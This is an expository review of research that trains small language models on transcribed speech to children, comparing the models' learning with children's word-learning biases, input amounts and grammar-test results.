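# Language models trained on speech to children as models of how children learn words

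## Children's word-learning biases and how a language model is trained

Children learn words slowly at first and then faster. An average 18-month-old says about 50 words and understands more than 200, according to *Word learning mechanisms* (He and Arunachalam, 2017). *Possible names* (Bloom, 1994) cites an estimate that children learn about nine words a day from then until the age of six. Psychologists have found that children's guesses about what new words mean follow regular patterns, which they call word-learning biases. The term applies whether a bias is innate or learned.

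More recently, researchers have begun training small language models (programs that learn to predict words from text) on transcripts of speech to children. They then check whether the models treat words the way children do.

### The problem of reference

In 1960 the philosopher W. V. O. Quine posed the puzzle behind this research. He imagined a linguist among people whose language she does not know. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The linguist will guess that the word means "rabbit", but it could also mean "animal", "white thing", that one rabbit, or "undetached rabbit parts". Pointing does not settle which meaning is right, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. Bloom adds stranger possible meanings for the word "dog", such as dogs until the year 2000 and pigs afterwards, or all dogs and also Richard Nixon.

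Quine wanted his rabbit example to show that meaning could not consist in events inside the mind. According to *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), it had nearly the opposite effect after John Macnamara brought it into developmental psychology in 1972. Psychologists noticed that children quickly settle on "rabbit", and they looked for what in the child's mind rules out the other possible meanings.

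A line of probability theory makes the problem exact. If a learner hears a word $w$ and considers a candidate meaning $m$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(m \mid w) \propto P(w \mid m)\,P(m).$$

"Rabbit" and "undetached rabbit parts" predict the same utterances in the same situations, so $P(w \mid m)$ is equal for both. Only $P(m)$, the weight the learner gave each meaning beforehand, can distinguish them. This weighting can be weak. A learner who meets a word in many different situations can in principle find its meaning among infinitely many candidates, as long as the learner has some ranking of them by plausibility.

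### The proposed biases

Ellen Markman, a psychologist at Stanford, proposed several of the best-known rankings. Under her *whole-object* assumption, children assume that a new word names an entire object rather than its parts, colour or material. Experimenters test this by naming an unfamiliar object for a child and seeing what else the child will call by the same name. Two- and three-year-olds first take the word to name a kind of object, whatever the grammar of the sentence suggests. Nancy Soja and colleagues found that when the experimenter names a non-solid substance, children instead extend the word to more of the same stuff and ignore its shape.

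The *taxonomic* assumption is that a name for one thing also applies to other things of the same kind. Young children asked to sort objects will readily put a dog with its bone. But Markman and Hutchinson found in 1984 that if the experimenter gives the dog a made-up name and asks for another one, children look for a thing of the same kind.

Children tend to extend a new object name to things of the same shape, which is called the *shape bias*. Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones demonstrated it in 1988. Scientific American's *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You're A Dog* describes the setup. A three-year-old sees a blue, wooden, U-shaped toy about two inches square and hears that it is a "dax". The child then sees seven more toys, some with the dax's shape in another size, some made of cloth or sponge, and some with the same size and texture but a different shape. Children accepted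 the name for toys that differed in size or material, but were much less willing to accept it for toys that differed in shape.

*Mutual exclusivity* is children's tendency to take a new word as the name of an object they cannot yet name. Markman and Wachtel showed three-year-olds a familiar object, such as a cup, beside one they could not name, such as tongs, and asked for "a dax". According to *Children's Avoidance of Lexical Overlap* (Diesendruck and Markson, 2001), the children chose the object they could not name about 80% of the time. When Justin Halberda ran a similar test on infants, 14-month-olds leaned towards the familiar object, 16-month-olds were at chance, and only the 17-month-olds favoured the new one.

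The early lead of nouns over verbs is a "bias" in a looser sense, because it is a fact about whole vocabularies. In Katherine Nelson's 1973 records of 18 children, names for things and individuals made up 65% of the first ten words, and action words 16%. Dedre Gentner argued in 1982 that nouns lead because it is much easier to match a noun to a concrete object than a verb to whatever it refers to. If so, nouns should lead in every language. Other researchers disputed this with data from Korean and Mandarin. In *Language as cognitive tool kit* (2016), Gentner holds that later evidence has largely supported the claim, though she is defending her own position. Early nouns also don't all name objects. In a study of 45 children aged 20 months that Bloom cites, only about half of the nouns named everyday classes of objects, and the others included "beach", "day" and "party".

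Verbs pose a harder version of Quine's problem, since people often say "eat" when nobody is eating, and nobody can see thinking. Lila Gleitman proposed that children use the sentence around a verb to work out what it means, which psychologists call *syntactic bootstrapping*. The standard demonstration is still an experiment by Letitia Naigles, which Zhu, McCoy and Frank (2025) describe in *The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited*. Children around two years old who heard an invented verb with a subject and an object linked it to one character pushing another into a squat. Those who heard it with two subjects joined by "and" linked it to the characters waving their arms. Younger children seem to use a cruder method, such as counting the nouns. He and Arunachalam report that 21-month-olds took "the boy and the girl are gorping" to mean that the boy was doing something to the girl.

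### Where the biases come from

In *The whole-object, taxonomic, and mutual exclusivity assumptions*, Markman (1991) argues that children learn words too quickly to be considering every possible meaning, so constraints must limit the hypotheses they start with. She points out that even an intelligent adult could never work out a word's meaning by considering every hypothesis and waiting for evidence to rule out all but one.

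Bloom complains that proponents of constraints were vague about whether the short list is innate, and then argues on their behalf that at least some constraints must be present before children learn their first word. To learn that words tend to name whole objects, children must already know some words, which they must have learned without the constraint. A constraint learned this way cannot explain how children solve the problem in the first place.

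Bloom did not accept the constraints as Markman and others had stated them. Two-year-olds use "forest" and "family", which name collections, and "milk", which names a substance. They also learn proper names and pronouns very early, and these don't refer to kinds. Defenders can reply that the constraints are only defaults and that other cues override them, but Bloom thinks this avoids the difficult part unless they explain what overrides what. He proposes instead that children connect grammatical categories to broad categories of meaning, so they make different guesses about what "a dax", "some dax" and "Dax" mean.

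Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002) challenged the claim that the shape bias has to come before word learning. In *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, they taught four invented names to eight 17-month-olds, who were too young to show the bias, in weekly play sessions over seven weeks. Each name went with two objects that matched only in shape. Afterwards the children extended new names to new objects by shape 70% of the time, compared with 34% for eight untrained children, where chance was 33%. Their vocabularies at home also grew by an average of 41 object names, compared with 14 for the untrained children. In a second experiment, children did not generalise in this way if they played with the same shape-matched objects without hearing names for them, or if they learned names for categories based on colour or texture.

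The experiment had only eight children in each condition, but it weakens the circularity argument. A child can learn a few names slowly without the bias, notice that objects with the same name have the same shape, and then learn later names faster. The training does not explain how the child learned those first few names. Smith and colleagues also leave open whether their account requires a child who can already perceive shape as a separate property.

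A different answer appeals to social understanding. On this view, the child in front of the cup and the tongs reasons that if the experimenter had wanted the cup, she would have said "cup". Diesendruck and Markson saw that this kind of reasoning should work for more than names. They showed three-year-olds two unfamiliar objects and told half of the children the name of one object, and the other half a fact about it ("my sister gave this to me"). Then they asked for the object that went with a *different* name or a *different* fact. A rule that each object has one name doesn't apply to facts, since a present from someone's sister could also be the dog's favourite toy. But the children tended to choose the other object whether they had heard names (82% of trials) or facts. Their choice also depended on whether the speaker could have known the first fact. Bloom came to accept a broad version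 of this view. According to LINGUIST List's *Psycholinguistics*, a review of his later book, he denies that children learn words from statistical correlations between words and their contexts, and credits the human ability to infer what other people intend.

Samuelson and McMurray, in *What does it take to learn a word?*, propose an even simpler explanation. Toddlers look longer at new things, which alone could lead them to choose the tongs. They also have short arms and a low eye level, and recordings from head-mounted cameras show that often only one or two objects are in a toddler's view when a parent names something. This makes Quine's problem smaller, because the word has fewer possible referents. Samuelson and McMurray also stress that picking the right object is different from learning the word. Two-year-olds who choose the novel object correctly are at chance on the same word five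 minutes later.

Some of this disagreement comes from the word "bias". In *The role of developmental change and linguistic experience in the mutual exclusivity effect*, Lewis, Cristiano and colleagues (2020) complain that psychologists use "mutual exclusivity" for an experimental procedure, its result, the inference behind the result and one theory of that inference, so people who reject the theory still have to use its name. Three senses matter for comparisons with machines.

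- *Observed behaviour*: children pick the tongs 80% of the time. This is what an experiment measures.
- *A prior in the mind*: the child assumes, before any evidence about this word, that a thing has only one name. This is a hypothesis about why the behaviour occurs, and an attraction to novelty would produce the same choices without it.
- *An inductive bias of a learning system*: whatever makes a learner, human or machine, prefer one generalisation over another that fits the same data.

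Every learner has inductive biases, including a neural network that wasn't designed to model children. Some of a network's biases come from its architecture and others from training. Ritter and colleagues treat the properties that proved useful for prediction during training as, in effect, the properties the network is now biased towards. Researchers can therefore ask whether a network's biases are built in or learned, as they do with children. With a network, they can also examine the learner's whole history.

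### What a language model learns from text

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives each item in a fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next. The vocabulary contains perhaps 30,000 words and pieces of words. The model's weights start out random, so before training it gives every item about the same probability of following "once upon a".

Training consists of prediction and correction. The standard measure of how badly a prediction went is *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next:

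$$s(w_t) = -\log_2 P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}).$$

Suppose that after "do you want some more" a model gives "milk" a probability of 1/2, "juice" 1/4 and "peas" 1/8. The surprisals of these words are then 1, 2 and 3 bits. An invented word with a probability of 1/1024 would have a surprisal of 10 bits. An untrained model that gives each of 30,000 items the same probability has a surprisal of nearly 15 bits for every word. A sentence's probability is the product of its words' probabilities, and its surprisal is the sum of their surprisals, so a three-word sentence whose words had probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8 has a probability of 1/64 and a surprisal of 6 bits.

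The *loss*, which training reduces, is the average surprisal over the training text. (Most software uses natural logarithms, which changes only the unit.) Inside the network each vocabulary item $v$ gets a raw score $z_v$, and the model turns scores into probabilities by $p_v = e^{z_v} / \sum_u e^{z_u}$. Training pushes the score of the word that occurred up in proportion to $1 - p_v$, and the score of every other word down in proportion to $p_v$. In the example, if the word was "milk", its score gets an upward push of 1/2, while "juice" gets a downward push of 1/4 and "peas" one of 1/8. The training program works backwards from these pushes to small changes in all the weights, then moves on to the next piece of text, repeating this many thousands of times.

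Training pushes the model to learn any regularity that lowers surprisal. It will learn that food words follow "some more", and it will form similar internal representations for words that occur in the same contexts, like "milk" and "juice". It has no access to the fact that milk is white, wet or on the table. The training procedure also contains no instruction about whole objects, kinds, shapes or one name per thing.

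The description so far fits a *left-to-right* model, which sees only the words before the one it predicts. The usual design is GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. A *masked* model learns to fill in hidden words from the context on both sides. BERT and RoBERTa are the well-known examples, and BabyBERTa is a small relative of RoBERTa made for speech to children. Suppose the verb is hidden in "Can you tell me more?", a sentence that Zhu and colleagues use. A left-to-right model sees only "Can you", which nearly any verb could follow, but a masked model also sees "me more", which makes "tell" a likely choice.

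Left-to-right prediction looks more like listening, since speech also arrives in order. But a child who has just heard a new verb can use the rest of the sentence to interpret it, and the masked model may be the better analogy for that. The choice of model also affects how it is tested. Zhu and colleagues scored their masked model on whether it ranked the missing verb first out of 30,000 items. For the left-to-right model they used *minimal pairs*, two sentences that differ in one respect, here the verb, and counted a success when the original sentence got the higher probability. Guessing would succeed once in 30,000 tries on the masked test and half the time on the minimal pairs, so the two models' raw accuracies are a poor basis for judging which has learned more about verbs.

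### What survives in a transcript

The training text in these studies is nearly always transcribed *child-directed speech*, meaning speech addressed to a child. Most of it comes from CHILDES, a public archive of transcribed conversations with children in many languages, which Brian MacWhinney and Catherine Snow founded in 1984. AO-CHILDES is a cleaned American English subset of about five million words, ordered by the child's age. Zhu and colleagues used a larger selection of about three million sentences, or ten million word pieces. These amounts are similar in scale to what a child hears, which is on the order of millions of words a year, whereas commercial chatbots are trained on trillions of words.

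A transcript records which words people said, in what order, and usually who said them, but not the objects in the room, where the speaker was looking, what she was pointing at, or her tone of voice. Some CHILDES transcripts include notes on actions and gestures, or links to recordings, but researchers normally remove these when they prepare text for a language model.

Losing pointing may matter less than one would think, because He and Arunachalam cite a count in which only 15% of parents' utterances came with a gesture such as a point. Losing intonation matters more. French 18-month-olds can tell from spoken phrasing alone whether an invented word is a noun or a verb. "La petite bamoule" means "the small bamoule" when spoken as a single phrase, but "the small one bamoules" when there is a boundary before the last word. Losing the objects themselves matters most, because every one of the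 classic experiments on object names depends on them.

A transcript also gives the model words already separated by spaces, whereas infants have to find the word boundaries in a continuous stream of sound. At eight months, they do this partly by tracking which syllables tend to follow which.

Jane Gillette and colleagues played adults silent videos of mothers with their children and asked them to guess the word the mother had just said. Zhu and colleagues report that after six clips per word, the adults identified 45% of the nouns and only 15% of the verbs. When the adults got no video and only the sentence structure around the missing verb, they identified 51.7% of verbs. A language model trained on transcripts also gets words without a scene, so one might expect it to do relatively well on verbs and to have trouble with the nouns that children learn easily.

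Models do have one great experimental advantage over children: researchers can easily train them on altered English, which nobody may do with a child. This method is called *controlled rearing*, after experiments in which biologists raise animals in controlled surroundings. Researchers train identical models on different versions of the input, so that any difference in what the models learn comes from the input. In one version of their corpus, Zhu and colleagues replaced the words around each verb with others of the same part of speech, so that "you can eat your supper when it's cooked" became "you can eat your one when it's built". In another, they scrambled the word order. They kept the amount of text the same and trained each model five times from different random starting weights, so that they would not mistake a chance effect of initialisation for an effect of the data.

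### How researchers measure children's vocabularies

Researchers comparing models with children usually get their data on children from parents. The MacArthur-Bates Communicative Development Inventory, or CDI, is a checklist of common words on which parents mark those their child understands or says. Parents of infants mark both, while parents of toddlers mark only the words their child says. The toddler form covers children up to 30 months old, and its American version lists 680 words. Wordbank, an open database that Michael Frank and colleagues built at Stanford, pools tens of thousands of completed forms in dozens of languages.

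From such data one can read off a word's *age of acquisition*, the age at which half of children say it. Few words reach exactly 50% in any monthly age group, so researchers fit a smooth S-shaped curve to the proportion of children who say the word at each age $a$:

$$p(a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1 a)}}.$$

The curve crosses one half when $b_0 + b_1 a = 0$, so the age of acquisition is $a = -b_0/b_1$. If a word had $b_0 = -8$ and $b_1 = 0.4$ per month, its age of acquisition would be 20 months, with about 31% of children saying it at 18 months and 69% at 22. This age describes a population, and an individual child may start saying the word many months earlier or later. It also depends on what parents notice and remember, and on counting the words children say rather than the words they understand.

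Researchers can't rely on parents' reports to find out when a model learns a word. Instead, they define its age of acquisition for the word as the training step at which some measure, often surprisal, passes a cut-off, and they have to choose both the measure and the cut-off. They also can't show objects, such as a cup and a pair of tongs, to a model that reads only text. To test for mutual exclusivity or the shape bias, they have to find an equivalent test in words or build a *grounded* model, which receives images, sounds or coded objects along with the words.

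With those adjustments, researchers can train a model on the speech a child heard and test which of the child's tendencies appear. The model has inductive biases, as all learners do, but no built-in rules about objects, names or verbs.

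## How much speech a child hears, and models trained on one family's speech

Nobody has a complete record of the speech any one child heard, so researchers record samples and extrapolate. A common estimate, from a 2017 study by Gilkerson and colleagues, is about 13,000 words a day. At that rate, a child hears about 19 million words in the first four years, as Chang and Bergen calculate in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2022).

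Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, gives a lower bound of about 100,000 words a month and an upper bound of about a million, or 3.6 to 36 million words by a child's third birthday. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, rounds the upper figure to 30 to 40 million. Recordings of 84 two-year-olds for *Growing Up in a Digital World* show a similar range across families. Software counted from about 4,000 to 34,000 adult words a day, with a mean of about 17,000. Gilkerson's and Frank's totals include talk that the child only overheard and may have ignored.

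Developers measure a language model's training text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) report in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* that BERT, a small model by current standards, learned from about 3.3 billion words. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 500 billion tokens. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, put the training sets of modern large models at $10^{12}$ to $10^{13}$ tokens, compared with $10^7$ to $10^8$ words for a child. Someone who heard 13,000 words a day would need about 210,000 years to hear a trillion words.

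Frank calls this difference the "data gap" and offers several explanations for how children learn from so little speech. Evolution may have given them some knowledge of objects and people before they hear any speech. They also see and touch what the words refer to, and they take part in the conversations they learn from. Some of the gap may come from the tests, since researchers usually give children simple tasks with a lot of support and give large models hard reasoning problems. His 2026 paper adds that children learn more from each word they hear as they grow older.

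The gap makes a large model's successes hard to interpret. If a commercial chatbot picks the object without a name when someone asks for "the dax", it may have learned to do so from text that no toddler could read, including descriptions of the experiments that psychologists ran on toddlers. A small model trained on transcripts can't have learned it that way, but it may fail because it had too little text. In *How poor is the stimulus?*, Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023) trained models on 8.5 million words of CHILDES and tested how they turned statements into questions. Given "the boy who is smiling can swim", a learner who goes by word order moves the first auxiliary and gets "is the boy who smiling can swim?" Children very rarely make such mistakes, but the models preferred questions built on word order. Yedetore and colleagues estimate that children hear 10 to 33 million words by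 age three, so the models had slightly less than the low end of that range. They would have liked to train on closer to 33 million words, but their source did not contain that much.

### What "trained on CHILDES" means

Training a model on CHILDES can mean training it on anything from 4 to 29 million words. AO-CHILDES, the cleaned American corpus, has about five million because it includes only speech to children up to the age of six. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2025) reports 4.3 million words for the same text, because it doesn't count punctuation and leaves out some duplicate sentences. *A systematic investigation of learnability from single child linguistic input* (Qin, Wang and Lake, 2024) uses all of the North American part without the children's own utterances and one-word sentences, which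 leaves 8.2 million tokens for training. *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* (Feng, Goodman and Frank, 2024) uses all the English transcripts, from about 11,000 conversations with children up to 13 years old. Its count of 29 million words includes the children's own speech and the labels that mark who is speaking.

The share of a child's input that AO-CHILDES represents depends on how much speech children are estimated to hear. *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (2024) estimates that the corpus's five million words are about 14% of what a three-year-old has heard, assuming a million words a month. At 13,000 words a day, the share would be 35%. A model trained on AO-CHILDES would receive more words than a child in one of Frank's quietest homes would have heard by age three.

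Keeping or removing the child's own speech matters more than the word count suggests. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, point out that researchers often call CHILDES a corpus of speech to children when a significant share of it is speech by children. Feng, Goodman and Frank kept the child's speech because a conversation with one side missing makes little sense, and they found that models did worse when the child's lines stayed in without speaker labels. But keeping the child's speech is a problem when comparing the model's vocabulary with a child's, because the transcripts show which words two-year-olds say, which is part of what the model is supposed to predict.

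Models also go through their text more than once. Bazin and colleagues found between three and ten passes in most of the studies they reviewed, and Feng, Goodman and Frank allowed up to 20 for one design and 50 for another. A model that makes ten passes through 100 million words has processed a billion, as many as a child would hear in 83 years at Frank's upper bound. Some defend this practice by arguing that people go on learning from their memories of what they heard, but Bazin and colleagues reply that its proponents give no evidence for this. Repetition also makes it unclear how many exposures to a word a model has had, because a word that occurs 20 times in the transcripts has been processed 200 times after ten passes.

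### The BabyLM challenge

The BabyLM challenge, a competition that began in 2023, is the best-known attempt to limit models to about as many words as a child hears. Entrants train a model on at most 10 million or at most 100 million words, and the organisers score it mainly on tests of grammar and language understanding. According to *Linguistic Structure Induction from Language Models* (2024), the larger limit is based on an estimate that children hear two to seven million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age 12, which the organisers rounded up to 100 million.

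The larger budget therefore matches the amount of speech an adolescent has heard. The word-learning biases appear much earlier. At 13,000 words a day, a child has heard about 7 million words by 17 months and 14 million by age three, so the 10-million-word budget is better for studying these biases.

Most of the BabyLM text is not speech to children. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) reports that CHILDES supplied 4.21 million words of the first year's 100-million-word corpus and 0.44 million of the 10-million-word corpus. About 40% of the text was for children if children's books, educational videos and simplified English are counted. The organisers explained that there were fewer than 10 million words of transcribed speech to children, and that children also hear other kinds of language. A year later they raised the share of CHILDES from 5% to 29%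 by using the whole English collection, including the children's utterances, according to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024).

Entrants to the BabyLM challenge may also bring their own text. Bazin and colleagues calculate that speech to children made up only about 10% of the training data of the 2024 winner, which mixed the official corpus with two collections of educational text. The 2025 winner on the 10-million-word budget used no speech to children. Because the amount of text is fixed, the challenge is a good way to find out which designs learn most from little text, but a high score is weak evidence about what a child could learn from parents' speech.

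### Models of a single child

A pooled corpus is also flawed because no child hears it. Each child learns from a few people who talk about the same meals, toys and books. Wang, Vong and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Structure in One Child's Linguistic Experience*, therefore trained networks on speech to one English-speaking boy between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The transcripts came from a head-mounted camera that he wore for several hours a week. After they removed his own utterances, about 225,000 tokens remained, which is about as much as a child hears in 17 days, but spread over a year and a half.

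Wang and colleagues used two simple networks. One, an LSTM, processes a sentence from left to right and keeps a running memory of it. The other averages the words on either side of a gap to predict the missing word, and it worked best with only one word on each side. Both networks represent each word as a list of 512 numbers, and the researchers looked at which words ended up with similar lists. Nouns and verbs formed two separate groups. Verbs that take an object separated from those that don't, and nouns formed smaller groups for categories such as animals and clothing.

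Some of the groups were unlike those a child would form. "Milk", "farm" and "cow" were grouped together, which Wang and colleagues traced to a picture book about a farm that the boy's parents read to him. In Markman and Hutchinson's experiment, children stopped grouping things by theme, such as a dog with its bone, once they heard a name. Learning from which words occur together gives a network no similar push to group words by kind rather than by theme.

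Wang and colleagues also blanked out words and had the networks fill the gap with a noun or a verb. For the last word of "we should turn on some lights", the LSTM gave "lights" a probability of 14.0%, "toys" 13.4% and "water" 9.5%. These guesses were the right part of speech and roughly fit the meaning. The networks could in some cases detect that "these" needs a plural noun and whether a verb takes an object, but they had trouble matching subjects with verbs.

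In one version, the LSTM also received an image from the boy's camera with each sentence. Its average surprisal fell only from 4.63 to 4.47 bits per word. Most of the gain was in predicting nouns and verbs, and the word groups stayed much the same. The small gain may reflect the limits of the recordings more than the value of seeing, because the things parents mentioned were often missing from the picture.

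The earlier work used one boy's data and two networks, a narrow basis for any conclusion about what is learnable. Qin and colleagues repeated it with three children, two of them from CHILDES, and six networks, including small versions of GPT-2 and BabyBERTa. Each child's text had between 212,000 and 240,000 tokens. In every case, the networks separated nouns from verbs and distinguished groups such as body parts, clothing and animals.

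To measure grammar, Qin and colleagues used Zorro, a set of 23 tests made of minimal pairs, such as "these dog can be brown" and "these dogs can be brown". Huebner, Sulem and colleagues (2021) had built it for *BabyBERTa*, using words familiar in speech to children. Guessing would give a score of 50%. The models trained on a single child's data scored between 64% and 70%, across all the children and networks tested. The same networks scored between 57% and 62% after training on a similar amount of Wikipedia, and between 78% and 88% on the pooled CHILDES text, which was more than 30 times larger. Matching a verb to its subject remained hard, especially when a relative clause came between them, and even the models trained on the pooled text varied widely on that test.

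At this scale, the amount of text mattered far more than which child it came from or the model's design. The pooled corpus was both larger and more varied, so the study can't show whether pooling helped for any reason besides size.

*Baby Scale* separates the amount of speech from its source. Feng, Tan and Frank used transcripts from the BabyView project, in which young children wore cameras at home, and trained separate models on the speech from each of 20 English-speaking families. Software produced the transcripts, which include the children's own words. They ranged from 1,170 to about 725,600 tokens per family and totaled 2.8 million. The researchers also mixed speech from 2, 5, 10 and 20 families, making each mixture the same size as the largest single family's transcripts. On each set of text, they trained two sizes of GPT-2 and two of a hybrid called GPT-BERT, each from five random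 starting points.

Mixing speech from different families made little difference when the amount of text was the same. The larger GPT-2 model scored 58.1% on Zorro, a grammar test, after training on the largest single-family dataset, 59.6% on two families and 56.6% on all 20. Trained on all 2.8 million tokens, it scored 67.1%, compared with an average of 55.2% for the single-family models. Pooling families in CHILDES may therefore be a smaller problem than it seems, at least for grammar, and the amount of text may be a larger one.

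Scores on two other tests stayed close to chance, which is 50% because each test offers two options. COMPS tests whether a model applies a property of a broad category to an invented word for something in that category. EWoK tests whether it assigns a higher probability to a plausible event than to an implausible one. The larger GPT-2 trained on all the families' speech scored 50.5% on COMPS and 50.1% on EWoK. The failure on COMPS matters for word learning because a child does something similar on learning that a dax is a kind of animal.

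Feng, Tan and Frank suggest that talk at home may be too limited to teach much about the wider world. They also trained models on 10 to 200 million tokens of TinyDialogues, a set of conversations with children that GPT-4 wrote. Scores on all four tests rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of training tokens. But the smallest TinyDialogues set was more than three times the size of all the home recordings combined, so the low scores from home speech may have as much to do with its amount as with its content.

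They also report large differences between families, which they connect with evidence that children learn more from varied and complex speech. Their results support this only weakly. GPT-2 did slightly better when trained on a family with 101,000 tokens than on the family with 725,600, but scores for the same family varied by several points depending on the random starting point. The larger GPT-BERT got its best single-family score on Zorro, 61.8%, when trained on a family with 3,457 tokens. No model learns much English grammar from a few pages of text, so a score around 60% on this test may mean very little.

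The researchers then computed 175 features of each set of text, such as how varied its word sequences were, and tried to predict the Zorro scores from them. Their linear method explained about two-thirds of the variation in scores for the smaller GPT-2. For both versions of GPT-BERT, its predictions were worse than always guessing the average score. With 175 features and only 25 sets of text, some features are likely to look important by chance. Feng, Tan and Frank also compared the models' word predictions with the ages at which children learn words, which the next section covers.

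### Is speech to children unusually good training text?

If parents' speech were especially easy to learn from, that could explain part of the data gap. The main evidence for this is BabyBERTa, which Huebner and colleagues trained on the five million words of AO-CHILDES. They compared it with RoBERTa-base, which has about 25 times as many parameters and was trained on 30 billion words. BabyBERTa scored 80.3% on Zorro and RoBERTa-base scored 82.6%, according to Hugging Face's *BabyBERTa 2*. Huebner and colleagues also found that training on speech to children produced better scores than training on the same amount of Wikipedia text.

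The Zorro grammar tests favor a model trained on speech to children. They use words such a model knows, and several of them use questions, which make up 40% of the utterances in the English transcripts that Padovani and colleagues examined. Qin and colleagues describe a similar problem with models trained on Wikipedia. One test requires a model to prefer "give her the purple bear" to a scrambled version, but their Wikipedia text had no sentences beginning with "give". The models failed because of the kinds of sentences encyclopedias contain, so their failure is weak evidence about how well a model can learn grammar from encyclopedias.

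To remove this advantage, Padovani and colleagues trained GPT-2 and RoBERTa architectures on CHILDES and on equal amounts of Wikipedia text, in English, French and German. On Zorro, training on speech to children helped the GPT-2 models and made almost no difference to the RoBERTa models. On BLiMP, a broader set of English grammar tests, models trained on the two kinds of text did equally well. On CLAMS, which tests whether verbs agree with their subjects, the models trained on Wikipedia did better in all three languages.

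Some of these differences could still come from vocabulary. "Daddy" occurs 7,028 times in the English CHILDES text and 5 times in the Wikipedia text, while "president" occurs 49 times and 1,473 times. So Padovani and colleagues built a new agreement test out of words that occur in both. They sorted nouns and verbs into ten bands from rare to frequent, separately for each body of text, and picked words from every band. This gave them one version of the test based on CHILDES frequencies and one based on Wikipedia frequencies. Each item keeps the verb and changes the subject, as in "the farmer arrives" and "the farmers arrives", and the score is

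$$\Delta P = \log P(v \mid c^{+}) - \log P(v \mid c^{-}),$$

where $v$ is the verb, $c^{+}$ the context with the correct subject and $c^{-}$ the one with the wrong subject. If a model gives "arrives" a probability of 1/500 after "the farmer" and 1/1000 after "the farmers", the difference is one bit in favour of the correct sentence, and the model passes.

The GPT-2 model trained on English CHILDES passed 63% of the test items, whether or not the items had CHILDES word frequencies. The model trained on Wikipedia passed 72% of the items with CHILDES frequencies and 75% of the others. The Wikipedia models also did better in French and German. Padovani and colleagues suspect that the CHILDES models did worse because their training text is repetitive. Only 27.5% of three-word sequences in the English CHILDES text are distinct, compared with 68% in Wikipedia, so a model can do well in training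 by memorising phrases. To check, they measured how well word frequency alone predicted each model's choices. Models that relied more on frequency tended to be less accurate, but the correlation was weak (−0.34) and could have been due to chance.

In a newer study, *Learning from Child-directed Speech in Two-language Scenarios*, Binyamin and Sulem (2026) found the opposite on CLAMS. They trained BabyBERTa on 2.5 million words of English or French. The models trained on speech to children scored 59% in English and 60% in French, while those trained on Wikipedia scored close to chance. With their RoBERTa design, Padovani and colleagues had found similar scores for speech to children, 57% and 59%, but 63% and 69% for Wikipedia. Their French text was no larger, at 2.3 million words. The most likely explanation is that the two teams trained or scored their models differently, and that this affected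 the Wikipedia results more. Binyamin and Sulem also found that Wikipedia was better for tasks that depend on meaning, such as answering questions about a passage.

Feng, Goodman and Frank made the widest comparison, training models on about 29 million words each of CHILDES, Wikipedia, film and television subtitles, the BabyLM mixture and TinyDialogues. GPT-2 scored highest on Zorro, 82.9%, when trained on the BabyLM mixture, and about 78% when trained on CHILDES, Wikipedia or TinyDialogues. The table compares the CHILDES and Wikipedia scores with those from the other studies.

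| Study | Words of training text | Model | Zorro, speech to children | Zorro, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | about 0.2 million | GPT-2, 8 layers | 66–70% | 62% |
| Padovani and colleagues | 4.3 million | GPT-2 design | 76% | 69% |
| Padovani and colleagues | 4.3 million | RoBERTa design | 66% | 67% |
| Feng, Goodman and Frank | about 29 million | GPT-2 | 78% | 78% |
| Feng, Goodman and Frank | about 29 million | RoBERTa | 58% | 61% |

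With GPT-2, the advantage of speech to children disappears by 29 million words. How researchers built and trained the model also affects scores, by much more than the few points that separate two kinds of text. RoBERTa scored 58% on 29 million words of CHILDES, while BabyBERTa, a small model of the same family, scored 80% on five million. Qin and colleagues got 88% from a GPT-2 design trained on 8.2 million tokens, ten points more than Feng, Goodman and Frank got from three times as much text, though the two teams used different versions of the Zorro grammar test.

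Feng, Goodman and Frank also ran a test that bears more directly on words, checking whether pairs that people judge similar have similar representations in the model. With GPT-2, the correlation was 0.24 for CHILDES, 0.32 for Wikipedia and 0.42 for both the BabyLM mixture and TinyDialogues. Speech to children also gave the lowest correlation with RoBERTa. The ratings come from standard word lists not made for young children's vocabulary, so CHILDES may have been at a disadvantage, as Wikipedia was on Zorro.

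The order of the conversations did not seem to matter either. Parents speak more simply to younger children, and psychologists have proposed that this helps children learn. GPT-2 scored 75.6% on the Zorro grammar test when the CHILDES conversations came in order of the child's age, 77.6% in reverse order and 76.9% in random order. Shuffling the utterances within each conversation lowered the grammar score by about a point and hurt word similarity more. That makes sense because the average utterance is about four words long, and much of the meaning of the words in "put it there" depends on the lines around it.

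Feng, Goodman and Frank think their results support the view that children learn so much from so little because they learn more efficiently, not because they get better data. It is plausible that children learn more efficiently, but the experiments can't show that their data is no better, because they only compared the text of what parents say with other text. A child who hears "cup" while someone holds one out has better data about "cup" than any transcript contains, and none of these experiments measures how much that helps.

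Speech to children may also teach models things that grammar tests don't measure. Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, trained a model on 10 million words of conversation between children and caregivers, in runs of three turns. It scored 56% on BLiMP, a grammar test, compared with 72% for a standard BabyLM model. But when they paired a child's real reply to a parent with a random reply of the same length, their model preferred the real one 64% of the time, and the standard model did so 58% of the time.

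## The order in which words are learned

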